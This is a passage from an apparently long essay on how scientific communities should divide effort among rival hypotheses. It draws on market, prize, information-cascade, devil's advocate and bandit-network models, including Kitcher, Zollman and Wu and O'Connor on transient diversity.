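So a group can learn without any of its members learning, as long as some member starts out near the truth. Suppose instead that half the traders always say 90% and the other half always say 10%, while the event happens half the time. The price starts at 50%, which is correct. If the event happens twice in a row, the optimists have 81 times as much money as the pessimists, and the price is 89%. In the long run the price is usually near 90% or near 10%, because rewarding successful traders upsets the even split of money that made the average right.

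A market of people who are each certain does even worse, because everyone who is wrong loses everything in the first round. Those who are left all agree, so nobody takes the other side of a bet, and the price stays at 0% or 100% however often the outcome contradicts it. Field two's camps can therefore hedge against one outcome, but they can't hedge against the next if resources go to the camps that succeed.

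The rabbit population should return to its old mix after each winter, because the odds of snow are the same every year. The traders' wealth should carry over from round to round. They don't know the odds of the event they are betting on, and resetting the distribution of their wealth would discard the evidence it holds about what has happened so far.

### A disease that comes once

Both arguments depend on many rounds, with the results of each round determining the resources available for the next. Kelly noted that a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week, and who can't reinvest his winnings, should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

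The market's guarantee is also very weak for a single round. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, with a hundred equally rich traders, the product of the market's probabilities for the actual outcomes is at least a hundredth of the best trader's product. Over a thousand rounds, that shortfall averages less than half a percent per round. In one round, the guarantee allows the market to give the true outcome a probability of 1% when the best trader gave it 100%.

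The new disease has one route of transmission. Until that route is known, the size of each camp depends on teachers, friends and grants. If the route turns out to be insects, the minister may move money to the insect camp, but it will arrive too late for the preparations that could have used it. The transfer would help with the next disease only if researchers who were right about this one are more likely to be right again.

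When a field faces a single outcome, it therefore shouldn't match effort to the odds just because seeds and gamblers do. It has to justify spreading its effort by diminishing returns or by an unwillingness to end up with nothing, and it needs some idea of how returns change with effort to decide how far to spread.

A health ministry that deals with a new outbreak every five years is a little closer to the gambler's position, but it gets only ten rounds in fifty years. In an example from Tal and Tran, a lineage with the fastest-growing mix could take around 500 generations to pull permanently ahead of one with a different mix. They also proved that, over any number of generations, the fastest-growing mix is the best choice for a lineage competing to end up larger than an equally well-adapted rival. The ministry has no rival to outgrow, and it needs the right equipment for the next outbreak.

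## Who takes the unlikely bet: credit, coordination or overconfidence

When each extra person adds less than the last, the best division of effort usually has somebody working on mosquito nets. In field two, the insect camp does this because its members are certain that insects carry the disease. A member of field one would have to do it while thinking there is an 80% chance the nets will be useless.

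### Competing for a prize

Kitcher approaches the problem with a second fable about chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual chemist the better chance, so everyone chooses it, and they still haven't found the structure. In a neighbouring country, the chemists care only about winning the prize for the discovery. If a method works, everyone using it is equally likely to win, so each chemist's chance of winning falls as more people use the same method. Some chemists therefore do better by building models.

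Suppose there is a similar prize for stopping the disease. The project that fits the true scenario always succeeds, and everyone on it is equally likely to win. If all hundred researchers work on air filters, each has a 0.5% chance of the prize, while the first to move to mosquito nets has a 20% chance. People keep moving until nobody can gain by moving, which happens when fifty work on air, thirty on water and twenty on insects, and each has a 1% chance. Field one now has the same split as field two, though all its members still think the odds are 50/30/20.

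Kitcher gets the same result for rival theories if scientists want to be remembered as early champions of the winner. If the probabilities on the evidence were 0.51 for phlogiston and 0.49 for Lavoisier's theory, a hundred chemists would split 51 to 49, and few would need to switch sides after the noon experiment.

A prize doesn't always produce the best split of researchers between teams, because someone who joins a team may win a prize that a teammate would have won anyway, which benefits the researcher but adds nothing to the field. Under square-root returns, prize-seekers still settle on the best split, 66/24/11. They move between teams until the average contribution per member is the same in each, and because an extra person always adds half of their team's average, the amount an extra person would add is then also the same in each.

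It matters more when a project's chance of success levels off as more people join. Suppose crystallography would find the molecule's structure with a probability of 60% if enough chemists used it, and model-building with a probability of 30%. At most one of the methods can work, and each extra chemist closes about a tenth of the remaining gap to that method's maximum. If a hundred chemists were each seeking the prize, 68 would choose crystallography, when about 53 would be best. They would still have an 88.7% chance of finding the structure, compared with 89.4% for the best split and 60% if everyone used crystallography.

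Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses this kind of reasoning to explain why scientists give all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. He argues that this priority rule serves to divide researchers among projects in the way that most benefits society. The rule sends more people to the most promising project than Marge, a scheme that rewards scientists for what they add to their project's chance of success. Strevens argues that this brings the community closer to the ideal division.

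### Where credit stops working

Prize-seekers can get stuck on one method if the alternative needs several people before it has much chance of success. Suppose each method needs twenty chemists to reach its full potential and achieves little with only one or two. If all hundred chemists use crystallography, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. In one version of Kitcher's model, a chemist who switched to model-building alone would have about a 0.2% chance, but five who switched together would have about 0.9% each. Kitcher concludes that science can benefit from laboratory heads who take their students with them when they change direction.

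Prize-seekers also need to know where everyone else is working. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists who chose between an easier and a harder project under the Marge scheme. They placed the scientists on a surface where distance represented difficulty of communication, and let each one see only the colleagues within a certain radius. At a radius of about 24 units, everyone could see everyone, and most scientists worked on the harder project because it needed more people. At 12 units or less, most chose the easier one, and below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder one. With a small radius, each scientist saw only a few colleagues on the easier project and overestimated how much one more would add.

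In other runs, the scientists could all see one another but disagreed about how hard the projects were, though their estimates were right on average. Between 1% and 7% of the scientists ended up on the wrong project, depending on how much the estimates varied, and as many as 12% did when the projects differed more in difficulty. In runs with 500 scientists, the easier project always got too many. Muldoon and Weisberg expect the priority rule to make such crowding worse, since it already favours the most promising project.

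The errors partly cancelled out when the two problems were combined. At radii between 5 and 9 units, scientists who underestimated the harder project's difficulty went to work on it, which relieved some of the crowding on the easier one. A mistaken minority can therefore help a field whose members can't see what most of their colleagues are doing, but only if its mistakes happen to lead it to the neglected project. A public list of who is working on what would address the lack of information itself.

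The reward for an unlikely project may also be too small. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites a study that randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that highly novel proposals got lower scores. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reviews similar evidence, including signs that the European Research Council's selection process penalised high-risk research. It adds that universities that judge researchers by their output discourage such work, because risky projects tend to yield fewer papers.

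*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) found that scientists pass up most opportunities for risky, high-impact work but take more risks than they would if they only wanted citations. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry used risky strategies more often than the typical author. This fits Kitcher's view that the hope of recognition draws people to unlikely projects, although the comparison leaves out everyone who took similar risks and won nothing.

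Credit can also shape a field when nobody is pursuing it. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) models a field in which no scientist switches projects to earn more credit, but credit affects which kinds of laboratory produce new ones. Risky science spreads if its successes earn a lot of credit. If risky science is hard to fund and publish, cautious laboratories gradually replace the risk-takers.

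Kitcher expects perseverance and personal loyalties to help, as well as ambition. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists' calculations seemed to show that no available force could move the continents, but the geologist Alexander du Toit kept defending continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because he did, even if du Toit was being unreasonable.

### A flaw worth ten dollars

Someone who defends an unpopular theory can hope to become famous for it. Checking an idea that everyone already accepts is less attractive, because the check will probably find nothing wrong. Wei Dai gave an example of this in the discussion that followed his 2010 argument for a spread of confidence.

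A hundred rational people all think an idea has a 99% chance of being true. Any one of them could find the flaw, if there is one, for $1, and knowing about it would be worth $10 to each person. Checking is therefore worth 1% of $1,000, or $10, to the group, but only 10 cents to the person who does it, so nobody checks. If one member wrongly believes the chance is only 80%, checking seems to be worth 20% of $10, or $2, to that person, so they check.

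The mistake has to be large. A member who gave the idea a 95% chance would value the check at 50 cents and wouldn't pay a dollar for it. Only someone who put the chance below 90% would pay, and that person would be overestimating the chance of a flaw at least tenfold. The mistake also has to be rare, because if all hundred members made it and checked at once, they would spend $100 to get something worth $10.

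Wei Dai gave a second reason for wanting real sceptics, which applies even to people who care only about the group. People judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion, so someone who doubts the conclusion is more likely to notice a flaw in the argument.

The sceptic loses money for the group's benefit, because the check costs $1 and is really worth only 10 cents to the person making it. Galef describes a similar argument about entrepreneurs, in which 10,000 founders end up worse off because each wrongly expects to create the next Google, but society gets one Google.

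But overconfidence may not send people where the group needs them. *Small Business Overconfidence*, a blog post, summarises a study of 18 countries in which the strongest predictor of starting a business was believing one had the necessary skills. Among people who started one, the more confident were less likely to have their business survive. Collins's *Overconfidence* describes a 2007 experiment in which too many people entered a market when it looked easy and too few when it looked hard. These studies concern people's opinions of their own abilities more than their forecasts, but they suggest that confident people may crowd into the popular project and leave the difficult one understaffed.

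### Dice, turns and bounties

Several readers objected that the idea can be checked without anyone being mistaken. They suggested that each member could roll a die and check the idea if it came up one, or that the members could take turns. The table compares these arrangements, assuming that one check will find any flaw.

| Arrangement | Chance that someone checks | Expected cost to the group | Expected net gain to the group |
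|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows their own interest | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| One mistaken sceptic | 100% | $1 | $9.00 |
| Everyone rolls a 20-sided die | 99% | $5 | $4.90 |
| Everyone rolls a 100-sided die | 63% | $1 | $5.30 |
| Everyone checks with the best probability, 2.3% | 90% | $2.30 | $6.70 |
| Members take turns | 100% | $1 | $9.00 |

Rolling dice to decide who checks needs no communication once everyone knows the rule, but effort is wasted when several people check, and the method fails when nobody does. It also gives members no motive to follow the rule. A member whose die comes up one still has to pay $1 for a benefit of 10 cents, and nobody else saw the roll. Wei Dai similarly said that people would accept the chance of having to do the work only if they expected the others to accept it too.

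Taking turns does as well as having exactly one sceptic. Over a hundred such ideas, each member pays $1 and can expect to gain $10, so everyone has a reason to continue. But it is hard to catch people who skip their turn, because an honest checker finds nothing 99 times out of 100, and someone who never looked would report the same. A group could ask for a written account of what the checker examined, but someone would have to read it.

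People who act as if they disagreed, for the group's sake, have a motive to check because they count the full $10. But they still need to know whether anyone else is checking. If they can't see one another's choices, all hundred may check, and their best remedy is to go back to deciding by dice.

A bounty avoids most of these problems. Suppose the group promises $100 to whoever finds a flaw. For a member who correctly puts the chance of a flaw at 1%, checking is now worth 1% of $110, or $1.10, which just covers the cost. Someone who sees a colleague already checking would expect only about 50 cents from joining in, so only one person has reason to check. The group pays only if there is a flaw, and the bounty then costs each member $1 for knowledge worth $10. Wei Dai's example rules out a bounty by assuming that the group can't cheaply collect taxes or enforce contracts. Research fields usually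 have funders who could offer the money. In fields without them, someone who overestimates the chance of a flaw may be the only person willing to check.

### Is resisting a cascade a mistake?

An overconfident researcher can help others out of an information cascade, as the example with air filters and water treatment showed. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes a model of this by the economists Bernardo and Welch (2001), who call such people "entrepreneurs".

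The survey adds an example in which the overconfidence can be tiny. If the second person's clue conflicts with the first person's choice, the odds are even. A calibrated person might flip a coin, while a slightly overconfident one follows their own clue, which reveals it to everyone else. Suppose each clue is right 80% of the time. If people flip coins whenever the odds are even, the cascade settles on the better project 86% of the time. If they follow their own clues, as in the earlier example, it does so 94% of the time. Following their own clue doesn't reduce the person's chance of being right, because the odds are even, so a calibrated person could adopt the same habit.

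Following one's own clue against stronger evidence does make a person less accurate. Rich and Liu calculated the effect for a standard experiment in which ten people take turns guessing which of two urns the experimenter has chosen. Each sees one ball from the urn, and its colour points to the right urn two thirds of the time. If the third person ignores the earlier guesses and goes by their own ball, their accuracy falls from 74% to 67%. The fourth person's accuracy doesn't change, and the fifth to tenth each gain two or three percentage points, 14 in total.

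Rich and Liu think this behaviour may be a form of cooperation. If people play many rounds in random order, a group in which everyone goes by their own ball when they come third is right about 0.7 percentage points more often, on average. But each member would do better still by following the crowd on their own turn while the others stay independent. This makes the situation a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each person is tempted not to. Cooperation can be rational if the same people meet repeatedly and can respond to one another's past behaviour, or if independent thinkers earn a good reputation.

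They prefer this kind of explanation because it would be a remarkable coincidence if people's mistakes regularly benefited their group. Bernardo and Welch had a possible answer. According to *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017), they aimed to explain why overconfident people exist at all by arguing that groups with some of them would do better than groups without. Rich and Liu consider such explanations incomplete. Within each group, people who follow the crowd get the benefit without making any sacrifice, so it still has to be explained why they don't gradually replace the overconfident people.

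In experiments, many people resist cascades. Rich and Liu report that in one study, 26% of guesses followed the participant's own ball when it conflicted with the total evidence. In another comparison, professional traders declined to start a cascade 51% of the time and students 39% of the time. The traders earned about as much as the students because they fell into fewer wrong cascades.

These results don't show why people went their own way. An overconfident participant follows their own ball because they think it is more likely to be right, while a cooperative one follows it despite thinking it is probably wrong. Experimenters could distinguish them by asking for a probability along with each guess. In one study, paying people for agreeing with the group instead of for being right raised the rate of cascades from 78% to 97%, but both kinds of participant would respond to such payments.

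Cooperation is also hard to enforce here because the others often can't tell whether a third person who agrees with the first two followed the crowd or drew a matching ball. Rich and Liu acknowledge this and expect reciprocity to work less well in larger groups. They also say of rational explanations for people's behaviour, "seek and ye shall find". If researchers can nearly always find such an explanation, finding one is only weak evidence that it is correct. Rich and Liu have therefore shown only that the resisters could be rational.

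### Biased people who argue well together

Real bias may help people argue. *Motivated reasoning* means looking for reasons to accept a conclusion one already favours. Hallsson (2018), in *Disagreement and motivated reasoning*, describes two of its effects. People who disagree can look at the same evidence and end up further apart, but their beliefs tend to improve when they discuss a question as a group.

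A well-known puzzle illustrates how this could happen. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose the cards that would test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is the E and the 7. Someone who believes the rule may look for confirmation and turn over the E and the 4. Someone who hopes it is false has more reason to look for a counterexample, and may notice that the 7 would break the rule if it had a vowel on the back. Although each looks for what suits them, together they search more thoroughly than either would alone.

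Rich and Liu's point about coincidence has less force here. If people reason largely to persuade one another, it is no coincidence that their biases are useful in an argument.

The benefit depends on both sides being represented and on people giving way when they hear a better argument. A hundred researchers who all favour air filters will mostly give one another more reasons to build them. Advocates are also poor judges of their own case, so a field that relies on them needs someone else to decide who won. Courts have lawyers argue and a judge or jury decide, and a lawyer can argue well for a client without believing the client's story.

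### Doing the dissenter's job without the belief

Galef considers whether people can keep a cheerful, confident attitude while believing their project will probably fail. She knows several people who do this, but thinks it is unclear how many others could learn to. If most people can't, overconfidence may sometimes be the best available substitute.

Some people may enjoy working where few others do. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, modelled a community of "mavericks", who avoid approaches that others have already tried, and "followers", who build on them. People who prefer uncrowded work would not need unusual beliefs to be mavericks in this sense. In their model, the mavericks stimulated the followers to discover more, and a mixture of the two was ideal for many kinds of research.

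A cascade is even easier to break. The third researcher could choose air filters, which the total evidence favors, and announce that their own clue pointed to water. Everyone else would then get the information that an overconfident colleague's choice would have given them, and the researcher would keep the better project. The announcement is an independent impression, like the votes of the quiz teams who privately trusted their captain. It removes most of the sacrifice that made Rich and Liu's problem a Prisoner's Dilemma, though a researcher might still dislike being seen to differ from colleagues. People would do best to write down these impressions before hearing what others think, because the impressions are hard to reconstruct afterwards.

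It is harder to do a critic's job without believing the criticism, because critics have to make other people think. Organisations often appoint a *devil's advocate* to argue against the favoured plan. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested how well this works in two experiments, and described them in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first experiment, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation to award in an injury case. All the participants favoured a low amount, and the replies they saw came from a program. Some participants saw only agreement. Others saw one person argue for a high amount, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter came up with more thoughts of their own and considered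 both sides. Those who faced the devil's advocate thought of more reasons to support the position they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group didn't know the first advocate's own view, knew that the second disagreed with the assigned argument, and knew that the third agreed with it. After eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, participants listed as many solutions as they could. Only those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions. What the devil's advocates believed made no difference, even when the group knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned argument.

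So the dissenter's belief was neither enough on its own nor necessary. In every condition of the second experiment, the person arguing against the group was an accomplice who typed comments from the same script. The "sincere" dissenter was acting too, but the participants didn't know that. The effect seems to have depended on whether they thought someone was objecting unprompted. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams* similarly suggests that groups discount an assigned critic's arguments because they know the role is an exercise. A field could hardly rely on hiring people to fake conviction, since the effect would probably disappear once colleagues found out.

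The two experiments measured thoughts and proposed solutions, not whether groups reached the right answer. Evidence from workplaces is somewhat more favourable to devil's advocates. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) describes research that included a survey of 41 teams at a Dutch financial company, and recommends that teams include at least one emotionally intelligent member willing to play the role. But someone who volunteers for it in a real team may well disagree with the others, whereas the experimenters chose a person and supplied a script.

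The Catholic Church has tried both kinds of critic. From 1587, it had a devil's advocate argue against each candidate for sainthood. It abolished the traditional post in 1983, but it later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had already called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against her sainthood. Hitchens resembled Nemeth's devil's advocate who believed the assigned argument, except that he had criticized her publicly before anyone asked him to. The Church decided his argument was irrelevant, but Nemeth suspects it still led to closer scrutiny of the evidence.

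A calibrated researcher can often object sincerely too. Suppose a member of field one sees a hundred colleagues building air filters and nobody making nets. They agree that insects have a 20% chance of carrying the disease, but disagree about what the next person should work on. They can keep pressing that objection without exaggerating the odds or playing devil's advocate. Nemeth's experiments didn't include such a dissenter, so it is uncertain whether colleagues would think as hard about an objection to their priorities as about a flat contradiction of their views.

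A member who thinks an accepted idea is 99% likely to be true has much less to object to. A bounty could persuade them to check it, though they might miss a flaw that someone who distrusted the idea would notice. The real sceptic is less useful once the search is over. If a check that catches half of all flaws finds nothing, the calibrated member's estimate of the chance of a flaw should fall from 1% to about 0.5%. A sceptic who began at 20% would still put it at 11%, and would have reason to go on objecting long after the group should have moved on.

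## Stubborn researchers and learning over time

A sceptic who keeps objecting after a check finds no problems wastes people's time if the idea is sound, but may be the only person who looks again if the check missed something. How stubborn a field's members should be depends on how they learn from one another.

### Choose, share, choose again

Philosophers usually study this with a model that the economists Bala and Goyal published in 1998. It treats research as a *bandit problem*, named after the slot machines known as "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines that pay out at different rates, and can learn about a machine only if somebody plays it.

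*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes a version with doctors who know how often an old drug works, but not whether a new one is better or worse. In each round, every doctor prescribes the drug they think is better. They then see the results for their own patients and for those of certain colleagues, their "neighbours", and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

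Suppose the old drug cures 50% of patients and the new one cures either 60% or 40%. In fact it cures 60%. Ten doctors each start out 60% confident that the new drug is better, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Each cure multiplies those odds by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. In the first round, each doctor gives the new drug to one patient.

If everyone sees all ten results, four cures or fewer will bring everyone's confidence down to 40% or less. Each doctor will have updated correctly on the evidence, but all ten will go back to the old drug. This happens 17% of the time, and the group can't recover from it because no new results come in once nobody is prescribing the new drug.

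Now suppose the doctors form a ring in which each sees only their own result and those of two neighbours. A doctor gives up on the new drug after the first round only if all three patients fail to recover. The whole ring gives up on it after that round only if all ten patients fail to recover, which happens about once in 10,000 times. Doctors who carry on also produce results that can persuade neighbours who stopped to use the drug again, though the whole ring may still abandon it later.

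### The bacterial theory of ulcers

The philosopher Kevin Zollman illustrates the danger with peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. From the late 19th century, some doctors blamed ulcers on bacteria, which several researchers had seen in stomachs, and others blamed excess acid. Both theories had supporting evidence for decades. Antacids relieved the symptoms, and a few doctors reported success with antibiotics.

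In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer published a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. He found no bacteria living in the stomach and concluded that earlier observers had seen contamination. Most researchers dropped the bacterial theory and worked on acid.

John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success. He couldn't get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. In 1979 Robin Warren saw bacteria in a human stomach, but other scientists doubted the findings he later published with Barry Marshall. Marshall drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

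Zollman thinks the field could have gone wrong without anyone behaving badly. Palmer's study was large and careful, and it was reasonable for each person who read it to turn to the acid theory. The field might have done better if fewer people had read the study, or if more of them had been too committed to the bacterial theory to believe it.

The case fits the model imperfectly. The doctors in the model are misled by random bad luck, which more trials would correct. Palmer used a stain that shows this bacterium poorly, so another thousand biopsies with the same stain would probably have misled him again. Warren used a different stain. Stubborn believers would have helped only if they had also tried other methods. Lykoudis was a stubborn believer, but he had almost no influence because so few people saw his results.

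### Two remedies that clash

In simulations published in 2010, Zollman gave each researcher an imaginary track record of successes and failures for each of two methods. Researchers add real results to this record and expect a method to succeed as often as the combined record suggests. A longer imaginary record makes a researcher more stubborn. Ten failures in a row lower the expected success rate from 50% to 14% for a researcher who starts with 2 imaginary successes and 2 imaginary failures, but only to 49.5% for one who starts with 500 of each.

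The two methods' success rates differed by only a tenth of a percentage point. Each researcher ran 1,000 trials per round for 10,000 rounds. At first, Zollman drew the imaginary successes and failures from between 0 and 4, so everyone was easy to persuade. Rings agreed on the better method most often, followed by rings with an extra person in the centre linked to everybody, and then by groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results. When he tried every possible network of up to six people, those with more links again did worse on average.

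He then made the seven researchers in each group more stubborn by widening the range of the imaginary records. When the upper limit reached about 3,000, the three kinds of network did about equally well. At higher limits, up to 7,000 in some runs, the order reversed. The fully connected groups were the most reliable by far, and many of the rings had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds.

The ten doctors show why the two remedies clash. A doctor who is 99.9% sure that the new drug is worse will try it only after seeing 18 more cures than failures. This takes about ten rounds if the nine others all prescribe the drug and share their results. In a ring, it takes about 45 rounds if both neighbours prescribe it and about 90 if only one does. A doctor who is 100% sure, like the members of field two, never tries it.

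Zollman concluded that a field needs *transient diversity*, disagreement that lasts long enough for researchers to test each option and then ends in response to the evidence. Either few links between researchers or stubborn beliefs can provide it, but together they can make the disagreement last far too long.

### A champion for every option

Mayo-Wilson and colleagues studied a similar model with any finite number of options, and proved what happens if research continues forever. They count researchers as successful if their chance of choosing a best option approaches 100% over time. Success therefore depends on what researchers choose, regardless of what they believe.

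One kind of researcher in the model, a "preferred action" learner, has a favourite option. At stage n, this researcher tries the favourite with probability 1/n and otherwise does whatever has worked best so far. That probability is 10% at stage 10 and 0.1% at stage 1,000.

Such a person can fail badly when working alone. They try their favourite first. From then on it is the only option with any results, so it is also the best so far, and they never try anything else.

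A connected group of these researchers succeeds if every option is somebody's favourite. The researcher who favours the best option keeps returning to it, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so their results come to reflect the option's true worth. Their neighbours see those results and switch to the option, and then the neighbours' own neighbours see it succeed and switch too.

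This guarantee depends on every option having a champion. If the new disease spreads through food, a field with champions only for air, water and insects may never find out. The theorem doesn't provide a way to draw up a full list of options.

The champions must also yield to evidence. Those who favour the wrong option spend less and less time on it and join the others on the best one. If the insect camp never yielded, it would keep studying its option, but the field would never reach agreement. The members of field two meet the first condition when there really are only three scenarios, but they fail the second.

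But the champions don't have to be overconfident. A member of field one who thinks insects have a 20% chance could agree to be their champion and follow the same schedule. The theorem would still apply, because it makes no assumptions about beliefs. Rich and Liu's doubts about real groups also apply here, since a camp that looks like a useful set of champions may not yield in the way the theorem requires.

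The theorem also sets no time limit. The 1/n schedule requires an average of about 7.5 tries of the favourite in the first 1,000 stages and about 14 in the first million. A field with a decade to prepare would need champions who try their favourites far more often.

### Good habits that fail in company

Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also prove that a method that works for one person can fail when a group uses it. In their example, a researcher usually does what has worked best but sometimes experiments with something else. The chance of experimenting at stage n is 1/n for someone who sees only their own results, and 1/n² for someone who also sees one colleague's. Experimenting less may seem reasonable when a colleague is supplying extra evidence.

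Suppose there are two options, and after ten stages the better one has produced nothing while the worse one has had some success. A researcher working alone will, with probability 1, eventually try the better option again. If two researchers share results, there is an 83% chance that neither ever will, because each experiments less when the other is there. Each researcher's chance of experimenting falls over the stages as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. These chances never add up to more than 1.65, however many stages there are, so another try is not guaranteed.

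Other methods work for a researcher alone, and in groups where everyone uses them, but fail among people who use different methods. Some researchers in the model choose options in proportion to the total success they have seen from each. Suppose one of them has ten neighbours who always prescribe a drug that cures 40% of patients, adding four cures a round to its total. A better drug, which cures 60%, can gain at most 0.6 cures a round from the researcher's own patients. The researcher will eventually prescribe the worse drug almost all the time, because they count successes and ignore how many attempts produced them.

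It is also a theorem that a group succeeds if every member uses a method that works with any set of colleagues. One such method is to try a randomly chosen option with probability 1/n, regardless of the number of colleagues, and otherwise to choose the option with the best average. A field whose members all do this can succeed without champions or false beliefs. The converse is false, because preferred action learners can form a successful group even though none of them would succeed with every set of colleagues.

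### How much bad news to ignore

People can also be stubborn in how they treat new results. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek out or accept evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. Gabriel and O'Connor added it to the bandit model and found that groups with a moderate amount did better than groups with none. In *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning* (2026), they add that too much of it leaves people unable to abandon bad beliefs, so the group stays polarised and fails to learn.

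The example of the new drug shows how a moderate bias can become harmful. Each doctor in the table works alone, treats one patient at a time and gives up the new drug as soon as the old one seems better. Two of the doctors overlook some failures at random and don't count those patients at all.

| The doctor | Chance of giving up the new drug if it is better | Chance of never giving it up if it is worse | Average number of patients before giving it up if it is worse |
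|---|---|---|---|
| Starts 60% confident | 44% | 0% | 10 |
| Starts 60% confident, overlooks a fifth of failures | 28% | 0% | 25 |
| Starts 60% confident, overlooks half of failures | 11% | 44% | no finite average |
| Starts 90% confident, overlooks nothing | 9% | 0% | 30 |

Overlooking a fifth of the failures makes the doctor less likely to drop a good drug, but also slower to drop a bad one. If the doctor overlooks more than a third, even a drug that cures only 40% of patients produces more cures than noticed failures, so further evidence tends to make the doctor more confident in it.

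Starting with too much confidence works better here than ignoring evidence. The doctor who starts out 90% confident takes only slightly longer to give up a bad drug than the one who overlooks a fifth of the failures, and is much less likely to give up a good one.

A doctor who is 60% confident that the new drug is better can get exactly the same results as the 90% doctor by deciding in advance to keep prescribing it until they have seen six more failures than cures. By the time they stop, they will think there is only about a 12% chance that it is the better drug. This would be hard to justify in medicine, because the doctor would be prescribing a treatment they believe is worse. The overconfident doctor still believes the new drug is better, but their patients run the same risk. A researcher who promises to give an unlikely project a fair trial risks mostly their own time and a funder's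 money.

### When slower learning is worth it

Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings, using at least 10,000 runs for each. They found that fewer links make a noticeable difference only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, little data collected by each per round, and nearly equal options.

With ten researchers running 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage was below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time and the other 50%. It disappeared when the better option's success rate was 52.5%. If an option succeeds 50.1% of the time, as in Zollman's simulations, nearly half of all 1,000-trial batches make it look worse than 50%. At 52.5%, only about one batch in twenty does, and ten batches combined almost never do, so researchers who see all the data are unlikely to be misled by chance.

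Larger groups gain little from being arranged in a ring, even when the options are nearly equal. With a hundred researchers and a 50.1% option, the rings found the better option 100% of the time and the fully connected groups 99.12% of the time. But the rings took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected groups. If each round lasted a month, the rings would take about 165 years, rather than less than two, to avoid a mistake that fewer than one in a hundred connected groups would make.

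Rosenstock and colleagues note that it would be odd to restrict the flow of data in exactly the cases where good data are scarce. They suggest relying instead on researchers who are more stubborn or more willing to explore, or requiring more evidence before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. The doctor who waits for six more failures than cures follows the last kind of rule. Rosenstock and colleagues still consider transient diversity itself a robust finding, because it was necessary in all the models they discuss.

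### What each remedy costs

Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, compare many ways to keep researchers exploring more than one option. All of them tend to delay agreement, and most have other drawbacks.

| What keeps options alive | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|
| Fewer links between researchers | Slow learning even when the problem is easy |
| Stubbornness or confirmation bias | Lasting polarisation if it is too strong |
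| Distrust between groups | Moderate distrust can help, but strong distrust can prevent agreement |
| Companies that keep their results secret | The companies learn from public research, but public researchers can't learn from theirs |
| A dominant group that ignores a marginalised one | Injustice, and the dominant group learns less |
| Grants for less promising work | Funders must coordinate, and the researchers risk their careers |

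Outsiders can also exploit disagreement. Wu and O'Connor mention that tobacco companies funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. When scientists use different methods, a company can fund those whose methods happen to give convenient results, without asking anyone to cheat.

They consider stubbornness a poor tool for policy, though it may well help science. A deep psychological trait is hard to adjust to the right level, and stubborn scientists who contradict a well-founded consensus may damage public trust. Zollman raises a similar worry in the summary of a talk about a later model. In that model, biased scientists could outperform unbiased ones, but small changes in who talked to whom could turn an excellent community into an abysmal one.

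Wu and O'Connor prefer to divide the work through funding. Most of the money would go to the most promising theories and a smaller share to the others, with more exploration where accuracy matters more than speed. Funders could use long-term grants to protect a few laboratories that work on unpopular options, and could compensate their staff for the risk. Where experts disagree about which proposals are promising, a lottery could choose among those that meet a basic standard.

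This plan depends on somebody knowing what everyone is doing, and on some agreement about which options are promising. In a field with many independent funders, or where companies pay for most of the research, nobody may be able to carry it out. A few stubborn researchers may then be the only people who keep working on an unpopular option.

Wu and O'Connor do see a use for temporary isolation. Four teams on the Event Horizon Telescope, which produced an image of a black hole, each used a different method and kept their images to themselves until all were ready to compare. This made their agreement more convincing, and they still benefited from one another's work afterwards. Forecasters delay exchange in a similar way when they write down their independent impressions before sharing them.

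### Do the models agree?

In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Smaldino, Pérez Velilla and Werling (2024) review six families of models and argue from them that anything that extends transient diversity improves the group's final solution, though the group takes longer to reach it.

In some of these models, people search a landscape of possible solutions for the highest point. Someone who only walks uphill may get stuck on a small hill, and a group that quickly copies its best member may all get stuck on the same one. In another model, players mix ingredients into a potion against a virus, and a successful potion can become an ingredient in a better one. Groups that split into small teams with occasional contact did better than groups in which everyone saw everything at once. Experiments with human players gave the same result.

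The evidence is mixed. Wu and O'Connor cite a 2012 study by Mason and Watts, which found that problem-solving groups with few links between members generally did worse.

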